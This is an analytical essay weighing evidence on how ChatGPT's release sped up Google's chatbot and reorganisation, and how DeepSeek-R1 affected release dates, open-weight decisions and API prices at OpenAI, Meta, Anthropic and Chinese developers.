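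Google released a small version of an existing model, as one would expect if it had been holding a product back and now felt freer to release it. Pichai's comment that "the window had shifted" supports this explanation. But Google also put new people on the project. An article in The Information from later in 2023 put the Bard team at several hundred people, who could prepare in a week a feature that might once have taken a quarter. Faster legal reviews account for part of that speed. Google would not have needed so large a team if it had only felt less embarrassed about its chatbot, so it must also have learned something about demand from ChatGPT.

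Pichai said on the podcast Hard Fork that the technology did not surprise him, because Google knew OpenAI's researchers, some of whom had worked at Google, and had followed the earlier GPT models. He was surprised by how well users received it. He said Google had looked harder at the ways such models go wrong, whereas users saw their potential. Co-host Kevin Roose also reminded him of a September 2022 interview in which Pichai had named Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and TikTok as Google's competitors, but not OpenAI.

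### The merger and Gemini

Google announced on 20 April 2023 that it would combine Google Brain, the AI laboratory in its research division, with DeepMind under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. DeepMind was a London company that Google had bought in 2014 and that had worked largely on its own since then. Jeff Dean, who had led AI research at Google, became chief scientist and gave up running large teams, according to Fortune (2023).

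Both men in charge of the merger have since connected it to ChatGPT. Lichtenberg writes that Hassabis acknowledged 2023 as a wake-up call. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai describes the merger and the creation of a team to scale up Google's computing power as important decisions "to meet the moment". According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of a later interview, Pichai saw people adopting AI faster than Google had expected and concluded that the company was too slow. He then merged the laboratories, put search under fewer leaders and began running a weekly review of AI products himself.

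Hassabis and Pichai also give reasons for the merger that have little to do with ChatGPT. Hassabis says that even Google did not have enough computing power for two projects at the frontier. That problem would have grown with every new generation of models, whoever released the first popular chatbot. Pichai says that Dean wanted to return to hands-on science because management took up too much of his time, which made it easier to choose a leader for the merged laboratory. The release of ChatGPT may well have determined when Google merged the laboratories without being the only reason for the merger.

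The merged laboratory's main product was Gemini, a new family of models. In the talk that NDTV covered, Pichai listed the start of Gemini among the steps that followed ChatGPT. Google launched the first version in December 2023. Pichai told Lex Fridman that Gemini was held up because Google needed time to build up its supply of TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. Ordering more chips in response to a rival's launch does not shorten the time needed to make them.

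### What OpenAI and Microsoft had already planned

According to OpenAI, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2023) also reports that OpenAI was already deep into developing GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, in line with the plan Roose reported.

Microsoft's project also began before ChatGPT. Its search team has said that OpenAI shared the new model with the team in the summer of 2022 and that this inspired the work on Bing. The chatbot that Microsoft presented on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT.

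Google would therefore have faced a rival's chatbot in early 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT in November 2022. It might have felt more threatened by Bing than by ChatGPT, because Bing's chatbot was part of a competing search engine. But Google would have started reacting later. It opened Bard 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. As a rough estimate, if it had taken the same 111 days to respond to Bing, it would have opened a chatbot on 29 May 2023, ten weeks later than it did.

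Two assumptions in that calculation may be wrong. Microsoft may have moved its own event forward after seeing ChatGPT's success, in which case Google would have had a longer respite without ChatGPT. Google may also have been planning to release a chatbot before the end of May anyway, which would mean that ChatGPT sped up the release by less than ten weeks. Pichai has twice made a claim of this kind.

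### "In a different world"

At a Salesforce conference in October 2025, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". This could mean that Google was about to launch anyway and ChatGPT changed little, or that ChatGPT made Google launch months before it wanted to.

He did not say when the few months began. Six months later, on Cheeky Pint, he said that somewhere in the multiverse Google had probably shipped its product "nine months later or something like that". Again, the starting point is unclear. He had just been talking about an early version of LaMDA, which an engineer at Google believed to be sentient in 2022, and he then discussed the presentation of AI Test Kitchen that May. In the table, "a few months" means three or four.

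| Phrase | Months counted from | Google's launch in the other world | Pull-forward compared with 21 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A few months" | ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | End of February to end of March 2023 | None, or about a week |
| "A few months" | Bard's opening, 21 March 2023 | Late June to late July 2023 | Three to four months |
| "Nine months" | ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | End of August 2023 | About five months |
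| "Nine months" | AI Test Kitchen's presentation, May 2022 | February 2023 | None |

The 2025 remark most naturally counts from ChatGPT's launch, because Pichai was describing the state of Google's chatbot "at that time" and explaining why the company had not released it first. But the nine months also read most naturally as a delay behind ChatGPT, and if both counts start at its launch, his two answers differ by about five months. He made these remarks casually, on stage and over a drink three years after the event, and probably had no exact date in mind.

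It is also unclear what he meant by a different world. He may have meant one where OpenAI waited until GPT-4 was ready, in which case Bing and GPT-4 would still have put Google under pressure in early 2023. Or he may have meant one with no rival chatbot, where Google would have decided entirely by its own standards. A March 2023 launch is hard to believe in the second case, given his comments about toxicity and risk, and given that Google released only a small model that month, with warnings, even under heavy pressure.

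The remark also suits him, because it lets investors believe that Google had the technology and everyone else believe that it was being careful. The internal slides from December 2022 are better evidence, since Google did not write them to explain itself to the public. If they gave the full plan for LaMDA, Google would have offered another limited test in May and an open chatbot later. That would rule out the two rows with no pull-forward. It would fit a gain of either a few months or the ten weeks calculated above, but the slides are too incomplete to establish which is right.

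### Who was reacting to whom

OpenAI's leaders wanted feedback from users, and they have also argued that early releases give society time to understand and adapt to AI. Pichai called this argument reasonable on Hard Fork and said he did not think OpenAI had been reckless. Only Roose's anonymous sources say that OpenAI feared a rival would release a chatbot first.

The order of events partly supports those sources. OpenAI rushed out a chatbot built on an older model although GPT-4 was only months away. A company that only wanted feedback could have waited, although it might have wanted the feedback in time for GPT-4. Elad Gil, an investor who joined the Cheeky Pint conversation, called ChatGPT's release "a little bit of a buried launch" after talking to people who had worked on it. A launch that quiet was probably not a bid for publicity, but a company can release something quietly to avoid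 being second.

OpenAI had some reason to worry that a competitor would launch first. Google had shown LaMDA at its conference and was letting outsiders try it, and Anthropic had a chatbot model that it had not released. If one of these companies was about to launch, the race would have begun in much the same way without ChatGPT, with another company releasing the first popular chatbot a few weeks or months later.

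The other possibility is that no competitor was about to launch, which seems closer to the truth for Google, judging by the slides. In that case, OpenAI hurried because it overestimated its competitors, and its early launch made Google hurry too. The November launch would then be a more important cause of the race, but it would be harder to say that OpenAI started it, because Google's public demonstrations may have contributed to OpenAI's fear that a competitor would launch first. Whether or not a competitor was about to launch, it is misleading to treat OpenAI as a first mover acting on its own and Google as the only company that reacted.

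### Which changes ChatGPT caused

ChatGPT almost certainly caused Google's staff moves of December 2022. Google made them after ChatGPT's release on 30 November, which is consistent with that cause but doesn't prove it. The memo and recording are stronger evidence because, by the Times's account, they linked the moves to the threat from ChatGPT.

The evidence that ChatGPT sped up the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is less complete. The timing fits, since Google announced the merger nearly five months after ChatGPT's release, but Microsoft had launched the new Bing and OpenAI had released GPT-4 by then. The shortage of computing power would have been a good reason to merge even without these releases. The best evidence is that Hassabis and Pichai both present the merger as part of a response. Executives do not usually gain by admitting that a much smaller company prompted them to act,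 so their testimony deserves more weight here than Pichai's remark about a different world. ChatGPT probably brought the merger forward, but it is unclear how long Google would otherwise have waited.

Google announced Bard and released it to the public on different dates, and the evidence about each is quite different. The announcement came on 6 February, one day before Microsoft's event. If Google had chosen the date for unrelated reasons from the roughly 130 weekdays in the first half of 2023, the chance of picking that day would have been less than 1%. The staff complaints about haste and the later confusion over Bard's purpose also fit a reaction to Microsoft. But Microsoft's project was older than ChatGPT, and this evidence concerns only an announcement, which is easy to reschedule, and a test that the public could not join.

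ChatGPT probably led Google to open its chatbot to the public on 21 March a few weeks or months earlier than it otherwise would have, though much of the pressure in the last six weeks came from Bing. An internal schedule from October 2022 showing a March launch would disprove this. None has come to light, although Pichai would have had good reason to mention one, and the December slides suggest that Google had no such plan. The launch date alone does not show that Google was responding to ChatGPT.

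Google's lasting shift of resources matters most for the argument about a race, and it is the hardest to trace to ChatGPT. Google did keep up its effort after releasing Bard, as a lasting shift would require. It built a new family of models in a merged laboratory, with a central team for computing power. By May 2026, about 900 million people regularly used the Gemini chatbot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google was still reorganizing the laboratory that year, when Hassabis moved from running it to being its chairman, as The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* discusses.

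Google has not published budgets from before and just after ChatGPT's release that show it moving chips or money to large language models and give ChatGPT as the reason. Such budgets would help distinguish ChatGPT's effect from a shift toward AI that had been under way for years. Pichai said in 2015 that the company should put AI first, and Google announced its own AI chips in 2016. In 2023, Google put much more of this effort into a single family of general models and a chatbot for the public.

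Bing and GPT-4 would have given Google most of the same reasons to make that change. They showed that a competitor had a stronger model and was willing to use it against Google's main business. They might not have shown as quickly how many people wanted a chatbot, but that would have become clear once OpenAI released the GPT-4 chatbots it was already planning. The November launch most likely led Google to begin its long reorganisation a few months sooner. Every later Gemini model could have come out earlier as a result, or the wait for chips could have cancelled out the time gained before the first one was released.

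## Release schedules and open models after DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's release plans before R1 are easier to reconstruct than Google's before ChatGPT. Google had not announced a date for a public chatbot, so its original plans have to be inferred from leaked slides and later remarks. A month before R1 came out, OpenAI presented its next reasoning model, o3-mini, and said roughly when it would launch.

### o3-mini, day by day

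OpenAI previewed o3 and o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, on 20 December 2024. At first, only outside safety researchers could apply to use them. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed a public release date. But Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded the closing words of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We plan to launch o3-mini around the end of January". The full o3 was to follow soon after.

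| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3-mini and plans a launch "around the end of January" |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman writes that the model is final and will ship in "~a couple of weeks" |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January | Altman promises o3-mini to free users of ChatGPT |
| 26 January | Altman promises subscribers to the Plus plan 100 queries a day |
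| 27 January (evening in California) | Altman writes "we will pull up some releases" |
| 31 January | OpenAI launches o3-mini, with 150 messages a day for Plus subscribers |

Altman's post of 17 January, which Windows Central's *OpenAI will launch o3 mini in a couple of weeks* (2025) reprints, is the most useful entry because he wrote it three days before R1's release. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, exactly two weeks after the post. Reuters's report on the post, carried by ThePrint as *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon*, also gave the end of January as the existing plan.

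WIRED nevertheless reported that OpenAI had brought the date forward in response to R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025). This is compatible with the public dates, because OpenAI may have been planning internally for, say, 5 February when it told the public "a couple of weeks". If that phrase can mean up to three weeks, the latest launch date consistent with Altman's post is 7 February, so R1 brought the launch forward by at most seven days. A larger shift is possible only if OpenAI privately expected to miss the date it had just announced, which is unlikely because it had already finished the model and begun the release process.

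Mercer and colleagues are therefore wrong that OpenAI launched o3-mini "in response" to R1, though OpenAI may have chosen the exact day in response to it. Shortly before the launch, BGR had told readers to expect the model on schedule and not to assume a connection with R1. Some later accounts overlooked the schedule. For example, TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims* says that OpenAI "was quick to push out" o3-mini after R1.

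WIRED's sources also said OpenAI was rushing before R1 existed. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of their account, OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024 on software it had not built for commercial use, and gave up some "experimental rigor" for speed.

### "We will pull up some releases"

In his post of 27 January, Altman came as close as anyone in the R1 episode to admitting that a competitor's release would speed up his own company's. He called R1 impressive for its price, welcomed the new competitor and promised to bring some releases forward. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) also quotes the next, less often repeated part of the post, where he wrote that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap and that he believed computing power mattered more than ever.

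Taken literally, Altman's post means that OpenAI would bring some releases forward without changing the research that would produce later models. He did not name the releases. He wrote the post on the day Nvidia's shares fell sharply, when investors and customers wanted to know whether OpenAI had an answer to DeepSeek. He therefore had reason to promise faster releases whether or not OpenAI had changed its schedule, so the promise should be checked against what the company then released.

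### Free access and visible reasoning

o3-mini was the first reasoning model available to free users of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). When Altman posted about the launch on 17 January, he gave details such as the model's simultaneous release in ChatGPT and the API, but did not mention free users. He promised them access on 23 January, as Tom's Guide reported that day in *OpenAI's 'o3-mini' is free for all users*. DeepSeek was already offering R1 for free in its own chatbot.

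The order of events fits a reaction to R1, but OpenAI had designed o3-mini to be cheap to run and may have always intended it for free users. Better evidence comes from a March 2025 interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, in which Altman said the DeepSeek episode had convinced him "to really think differently about what we put in the free tier". His example was the upcoming GPT-5. R1 probably affected free access to o3-mini too, but he has not said so directly.

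OpenAI also raised the limit for paying users. Altman promised Plus subscribers 100 queries a day on 26 January, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, and five days later they got 150. In between, DeepSeek's app had become famous and American technology shares had fallen. OpenAI gave no reason for the increase. Both changes gave people more access to a model that OpenAI had already finished.

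The evidence about visible reasoning is much stronger. OpenAI's o1 wrote out its intermediate steps but hid them from users, partly so that competitors could not train their own models on them. R1 displayed its steps in full. o3-mini still hid its reasoning at launch, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*. That same day, a user asked Altman and several colleagues during a public Q&A on Reddit whether OpenAI would reveal the steps. Altman replied that OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version, with "credit to r1 for updating us", according to the headset maker Vive's blog. The change arrived on 6 February, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Announces Updated 'Chain of Thought' for o3-mini* (2025).

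Altman's remark suggests that R1 influenced OpenAI's decision, since it is hard to see why he would credit a competitor with a decision that OpenAI had already made. Earlier models strengthen the case. *Reasoning in High Gear* lists two others that showed their steps, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both came out in late 2024, and OpenAI did not follow their example. The public reaction changed in January, when people saw a model reason and liked it. Altman told Stratechery that by hiding the steps OpenAI had left room for someone else "to have a viral moment".

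OpenAI had therefore learned about demand, much as Google had from ChatGPT. It changed a setting in a finished product, which took six days. The change had no direct effect on when OpenAI would train its next model, though it may have given competitors more to learn from.

### Deep Research and the full o3

OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February, thirteen days after R1. OpenAI is not known to have publicly promised the product before R1, so there is no earlier date to compare. Thirteen days is too short to build and test such a product from scratch, so R1 may have affected the launch date but could hardly have affected the decision to develop it. Google had released a similar product with the same name in December 2024, which gave OpenAI another reason to hurry.

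The full o3 is a better test of Altman's promise, because it was OpenAI's most capable model and he had said in December that it would follow o3-mini shortly. In February, he announced that OpenAI would build o3's features into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. According to TweakTown, he wanted to simplify a confusing range of products. OpenAI later reversed that decision and released o3 on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini.

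o3 arrived late, which suggests that R1 did not make OpenAI hurry in general. o3 might have taken even longer without R1, or serving millions of new o3-mini users might have left too few chips for it, but nobody has published evidence for either. The only launches that R1 may have brought forward are o3-mini, by a week at most, and Deep Research, by an unknown amount.

### OpenAI's turn to open weights

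OpenAI had not released the weights of a new general language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In the Reddit session on 31 January, a user asked whether OpenAI would consider publishing model weights. Altman replied that the company was discussing it and he personally thought it had been "on the wrong side of history" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that some colleagues disagreed and that it was "not our current highest priority".

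Another user asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), he replied that OpenAI would produce better models but would have a smaller lead than in previous years. He did not present open weights as a remedy for the smaller lead.

By March Altman was more definite. In an interview, Ben Thompson of Stratechery mentioned a policy paper in which OpenAI had worried about companies building on DeepSeek's freely available models, and asked whether the solution was to make OpenAI's own models freely available. Altman said he thought so. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. The company postponed the release in June, and again in July to run more safety tests. It released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025,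 197 days after R1.

R1 seems to have influenced OpenAI's position on open models. Meta had been publishing the weights of capable models since 2023, and the French company Mistral had done so too, but OpenAI had not changed its position in response. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive publicly called its closed policy a mistake. R1 may have had more effect because it was the first open model to come close to OpenAI's best publicly available one. Unlike Meta's models, it made the closed policy look like a disadvantage for OpenAI.

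Altman also had other reasons. Thompson asked him which would be worth more in five years, a website with a billion daily users or the most advanced model, and he chose the website. A company that believes this has less to lose by giving a model away, and ChatGPT's popularity would have led OpenAI to that view without DeepSeek. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day* (Goldman, 2025) describes the decision in its headline as "not just about DeepSeek".

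Altman also made a version of the replaceability argument. He told Thompson that AI was going to spread everywhere and that it hardly mattered whether the model that did something bad came from OpenAI or someone else, but he added that he would still like OpenAI to be as responsible as it could. The argument is weaker for open weights than for a chatbot, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. It also depends on what others have already released, and R1 was the strongest example he could have had in mind.

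OpenAI's turn to open weights is the clearest reversal of a stated policy in either episode, though it was only partial. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, including GPT-5, which it released two days after gpt-oss. Google's changes after ChatGPT were larger, but Google had been moving toward AI for years and mostly went further in that direction. OpenAI's decision to show its models' reasoning steps is better evidence that R1 caused a change, because Altman named R1 as the reason.

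OpenAI's open-weight release was also slow. It took more than six months and was postponed twice, while a company rushing to match a rival would usually move faster. Opening the weights changed who could use and modify OpenAI's technology, but there is no sign that it made the next frontier model arrive sooner.

### Meta

Meta reacted more visibly than any other American developer. Its Llama models were the best-known open-weight models, so R1 competed with them directly. Meta had also fallen behind in reasoning models, partly because it had less experience with reinforcement learning, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*.

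*Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) summarizes a report from The Information that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek. Two were to work out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run. A third was to find out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth was to consider restructuring Llama along the lines of DeepSeek's models. A director of AI infrastructure had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model could beat even the next version of Llama. Meta replied that it regularly evaluated all competing models.

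If the reports are accurate, they are good evidence that DeepSeek changed what Meta's engineers did, because routine evaluation rarely needs four teams with separate assignments. It is less clear whether the cause was R1 or V3, the base model that DeepSeek had described in detail in December. Three of the four assignments, those on cost and architecture, concerned features that R1 had inherited from V3, so Meta could have formed those three teams a month earlier. R1 may have mattered mainly because its fame made DeepSeek's earlier work hard for managers to ignore.

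The reaction seems to have slowed Meta down. Siegler quotes a CNBC report that traces the troubles of Llama 4, Meta's next model, to January 2025, when R1 led the company to reconsider Llama's architecture. DeepSeek's models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, to save computing power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had planned Llama 4 for early 2025, but the company postponed it at least twice, Huang reported in *Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups*. The first two models came out in April. Meta postponed the largest, Behemoth, from early summer to the autumn or later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025).

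CNBC's sources were anonymous and may have preferred to blame the delay on R1 rather than on Meta's own problems. Meta was also struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a launch, and might have struggled even without R1. Still, the episode shows that a release can make a competitor work harder and launch later. If the new architecture made later Llama models better or cheaper, Meta may have gained in the long run, but it then changed its whole strategy.

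Meta moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, and by December 2025 it was working on a model code-named Avocado that it might keep closed. Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) reports that some people at Meta were upset that R1 had used parts of Llama's architecture, and that this strengthened the case for changing Meta's open strategy. DeepSeek trained R1 from its own base model, and used Llama itself only for two of the six smaller models it released alongside R1. Meta's expensive new recruits also favoured closed models, so R1 was at most one influence among several.

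The release of DeepSeek-R1 gave OpenAI a reason to open a model, because it saw users and developers going to a free competitor. It also gave Meta a reason to close one, because Meta saw others profiting from work it had paid for.

### Anthropic and the argument that R1 was on trend

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's costs were about what anyone in the industry should have expected. He disagreed with those who thought DeepSeek had upset the economics of AI.

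He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year. DeepSeek trained V3 roughly a year after the American models with which people compared it. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, and he put the difference at a further factor of two. A training cost about eight times lower would therefore have been normal:

4 (one year of progress) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

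DeepSeek put V3's cost at about $5.6 million. V3 would have beaten the trend only if comparable American models had cost more than eight times that, or about $45 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so by his reckoning V3 was on the trend or slightly behind it.

The conclusion depends on Amodei's factor of four, which was a guess. The only published estimate he mentions from his own team, dated 2020, was a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, costs would have been expected to fall only 3.4-fold, and V3 would have beaten the trend if Sonnet had cost more than about $19 million, which it evidently did. Amodei preferred the higher figure because progress had probably sped up since 2020 and the old estimate left out better hardware and other gains in efficiency. He was in a good position to know, but he also ran a competing company and wanted to show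 that DeepSeek's success was no argument against limits on chip exports to China.

He was more dismissive of R1. He wrote that it "essentially replicates" o1 and was probably very cheap to produce once V3 existed. Because companies had just begun to spend money on training models to reason, even a small budget brought large gains, and several companies could briefly build good reasoning models. He expected this to end as spending rose.

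If Amodei was right, well-informed competitors learned little about costs from R1, but it could still have sped them up. He conceded that American and Chinese companies would soon adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements they had not already found, and would use the savings to train better models for the same money. The speedup would last, but its size depends on how much the leading companies had yet to discover. He expected American companies to reach similar costs mostly without copying DeepSeek.

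Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, five weeks after R1. No public evidence shows that R1 changed the date, and Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had already found this kind of training effective. He told the podcast ChinaTalk that for over a year Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer. Because it was already following DeepSeek closely, Anthropic had less reason to change its plans when R1 came out in January.

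Amodei did respond politically. He called export controls more important than they had been a week earlier, and explained on ChinaTalk how they related to safety. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, its companies might spend six months of that lead making their systems safe. If the two countries were level, the companies could not do so without falling behind. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, too, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Amodei accepted that American developers would also have to accelerate to some extent, which would mean "less time you have to be careful". An executive who holds this view may respond to a close rival by trying to slow it down, a reaction that release schedules do not show.

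Amodei's essay does not mention R1's open weights, as Willison (2025) noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei said on ChinaTalk that Anthropic had seen no evidence that customers preferred a model because its weights were open, and that 80 to 90% of a competitor's importance came from how strong its model was. This view helps explain why Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in releasing open-weight models.

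### Google and the Chinese companies

Google had less to learn from R1 than Meta did, because it had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month earlier. No leaked memo or dated plan shows that Google moved a launch because of R1. This absence is weak evidence that Google did not react, since the memo and slides from December 2022 became public only through leaks.

In China the reaction was quicker and easier to see. Alibaba released a general model, Qwen2.5-Max, on 29 January, the first day of the Chinese New Year holiday, and compared it with DeepSeek-V3. The timing suggests that Alibaba was under some pressure. In February the search company Baidu, whose chief executive had long defended closed models, announced that it would open its next generation of Ernie models from 30 June. Together with gpt-oss, Baidu's decision suggests that R1 made it harder for companies with closed models to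 avoid releasing open weights.

### R1 as a reply to o1

DeepSeek was itself following OpenAI, which previewed o1 in September 2024. In November, DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of its competing model. On 20 December, a month before R1's release, Willison was already listing R1-Lite-Preview, QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as models similar to o1.

OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it trained o1. But according to Lawfare, the method was probably simple and much like the one DeepSeek later published with R1. Other companies could therefore work it out independently.

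In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI launched o1, DeepSeek had already published the group-scoring method that R1 uses, as part of its work on a model for mathematics. It might have built a reasoning model without o1, though probably later, because o1 showed how far the approach could go. There is therefore a good case that o1 sped up DeepSeek, and it is stronger than the case that R1 sped up OpenAI.

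Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day as R1. Neither release can have caused the other, since each company had to train its model and write its paper beforehand. The timing suggests a common cause. The obvious candidate is o1, but both companies also had strong base models and a large body of published research to draw on, and both may have wanted to publish before the New Year holiday. If several teams reach the same result within a few months, removing any one of them barely changes when the result first appears. Without R1, the public would still have had Kimi k1.5 that day and o3-mini around the end of the month.

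Close release dates don't show that the companies worked independently, though, because developers who watch each other and hurry will also release at about the same time. Moonshot might have taken until March if it had not feared that DeepSeek or Alibaba would publish first. The companies have not disclosed when each project began or whether its deadline moved, which we would need to know to tell the two explanations apart.

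The other models also could not replace R1 in every respect. Moonshot did not release the weights of Kimi k1.5, and Google did not release Gemini's. Alibaba published QwQ's weights, but QwQ was a smaller preview model and attracted far less attention. Only R1 combined performance close to o1's with open weights, a detailed recipe and a free chatbot that millions of people tried. The best-documented reactions concerned these features. OpenAI revealed more of its models' reasoning and later published weights, but as far as anyone can tell, it hardly changed the release dates of its reasoning models.

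## Price cuts after DeepSeek-R1

R1 may also have changed what OpenAI charged for its reasoning models. Developers that sell models through an API charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They quote prices per million tokens, with a higher price for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text a customer sends). Reasoning models also write intermediate steps, which customers pay for as output even if they can't see them.

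### R1's price and o1's

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, with a discount for input its servers had recently processed, and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. At those prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, most of them reasoning, would cost 63 cents with o1 and 2.3 cents with R1.

Some of that gap was probably profit margin. OpenAI charged six times as much per token for o1 as for GPT-4o, its main general model, while DeepSeek charged about twice as much for R1 as for V3. But OpenAI has never disclosed o1's size, so o1 may have cost more to run.

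Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, it could not keep the price high. As Taboga points out, the cost of renting chips limits what anyone can charge for an open model. If a server costs $20 an hour to rent and produces 10 million tokens in that time, each million tokens costs $2. A host that charged $10 per million would soon lose its customers to one that charged $3.

No such limit applies to o1, because only OpenAI and its partners can run it. OpenAI loses only the customers who find R1 good enough, and many customers stayed with closed models. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of its traffic. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance. Customers were also paying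 for reliability and to avoid the trouble of switching models. Some customers left, including the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved millions of dollars.

### What other developers charged

The table compares each new price with that of the developer's closest earlier model. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, with input first.

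| Date | Model | Price | Earlier price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI o1 (in the API) | 15 / 60 | o1-preview, 15 / 60 | None |
| 31 December | Alibaba Qwen-VL | – | – | Down by up to 85% |
| **20 January 2025** | **DeepSeek-R1** | **0.55 / 2.19** | – | – |
| 31 January | OpenAI o3-mini | 1.10 / 4.40 | o1-mini, 3 / 12 | Down 63% |
| 5 February | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.10 / 0.40 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.075 / 0.30 | Up 33% |
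| February | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.075 / 0.30 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.075 / 0.30 | None |
| 24 February | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 / 15 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3 / 15 | None |
| 27 February | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 75 / 150 | GPT-4o, 2.50 / 10 | Up 30-fold and 15-fold |
| 19 March | OpenAI o1-pro | 150 / 600 | o1, 15 / 60 | Up tenfold |
| April | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.25 / 10 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.25 / 5 | Output price doubled |
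| 14 April | OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 2 / 8 | GPT-4o, 2.50 / 10 | Down 20% |
| 16 April | OpenAI o3 | 10 / 40 | o1, 15 / 60 | Down 33% |
| 22 May | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 / 15 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3 / 15 | None |
| 10 June | OpenAI o3 | 2 / 8 | o3, 10 / 40 | Down 80% |

After R1, only OpenAI lowered its prices, and it also launched two of its most expensive models within two months. The developers' new models were usually better than their old ones, so customers often got more for the same money. But the June cut to o3 was the only time after R1 that one of these developers lowered the price of a model it was already selling. Such cuts are rare. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found only one price change for an existing closed model in data from April 2024 to November 2025.

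Google had little reason to react because its models were already cheap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average of input and output prices at $0.18 per million tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash and $0.48 for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored slightly higher on a test of PhD-level science. Even Google's cheapest Gemini 2.0 model, Flash-Lite, cost about twice as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, launched in October 2024. Anthropic kept the price of its Sonnet models the same throughout.

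### Whether OpenAI cut prices twice in days

Mercer and colleagues wrote in early February 2025 that OpenAI had "already cut their prices twice in recent days", but gave no source. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a public record of changes to the API, lists no price cut between R1's release and early February. The first cut listed after R1 is to o3, in June. The changelog doesn't include every price cut, since its August 2024 entry for a new version of GPT-4o omits that the version was cheaper. But two cuts within days would also conflict with the data that Gundlach and colleagues collected.

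There is no good evidence that OpenAI cut prices twice. Mercer and colleagues may have been thinking of the launch of o3-mini, which cost less than o1-mini. *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI removed o1-mini's API price from its website around the same time, which might have looked like a second cut.

o3-mini's input price was exactly twice R1's, and its output price almost exactly twice. This might mean that OpenAI chose the price with R1 in mind. However, OpenAI usually charged four times as much for output as for input, and so did DeepSeek for R1, so once the input prices matched in this way the output prices would too. A single round ratio could easily be a coincidence. An internal document showing when OpenAI set the price would settle the question, but none is public.

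### How much the trend explains

AI prices were falling quickly long before R1. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score over time on tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up.

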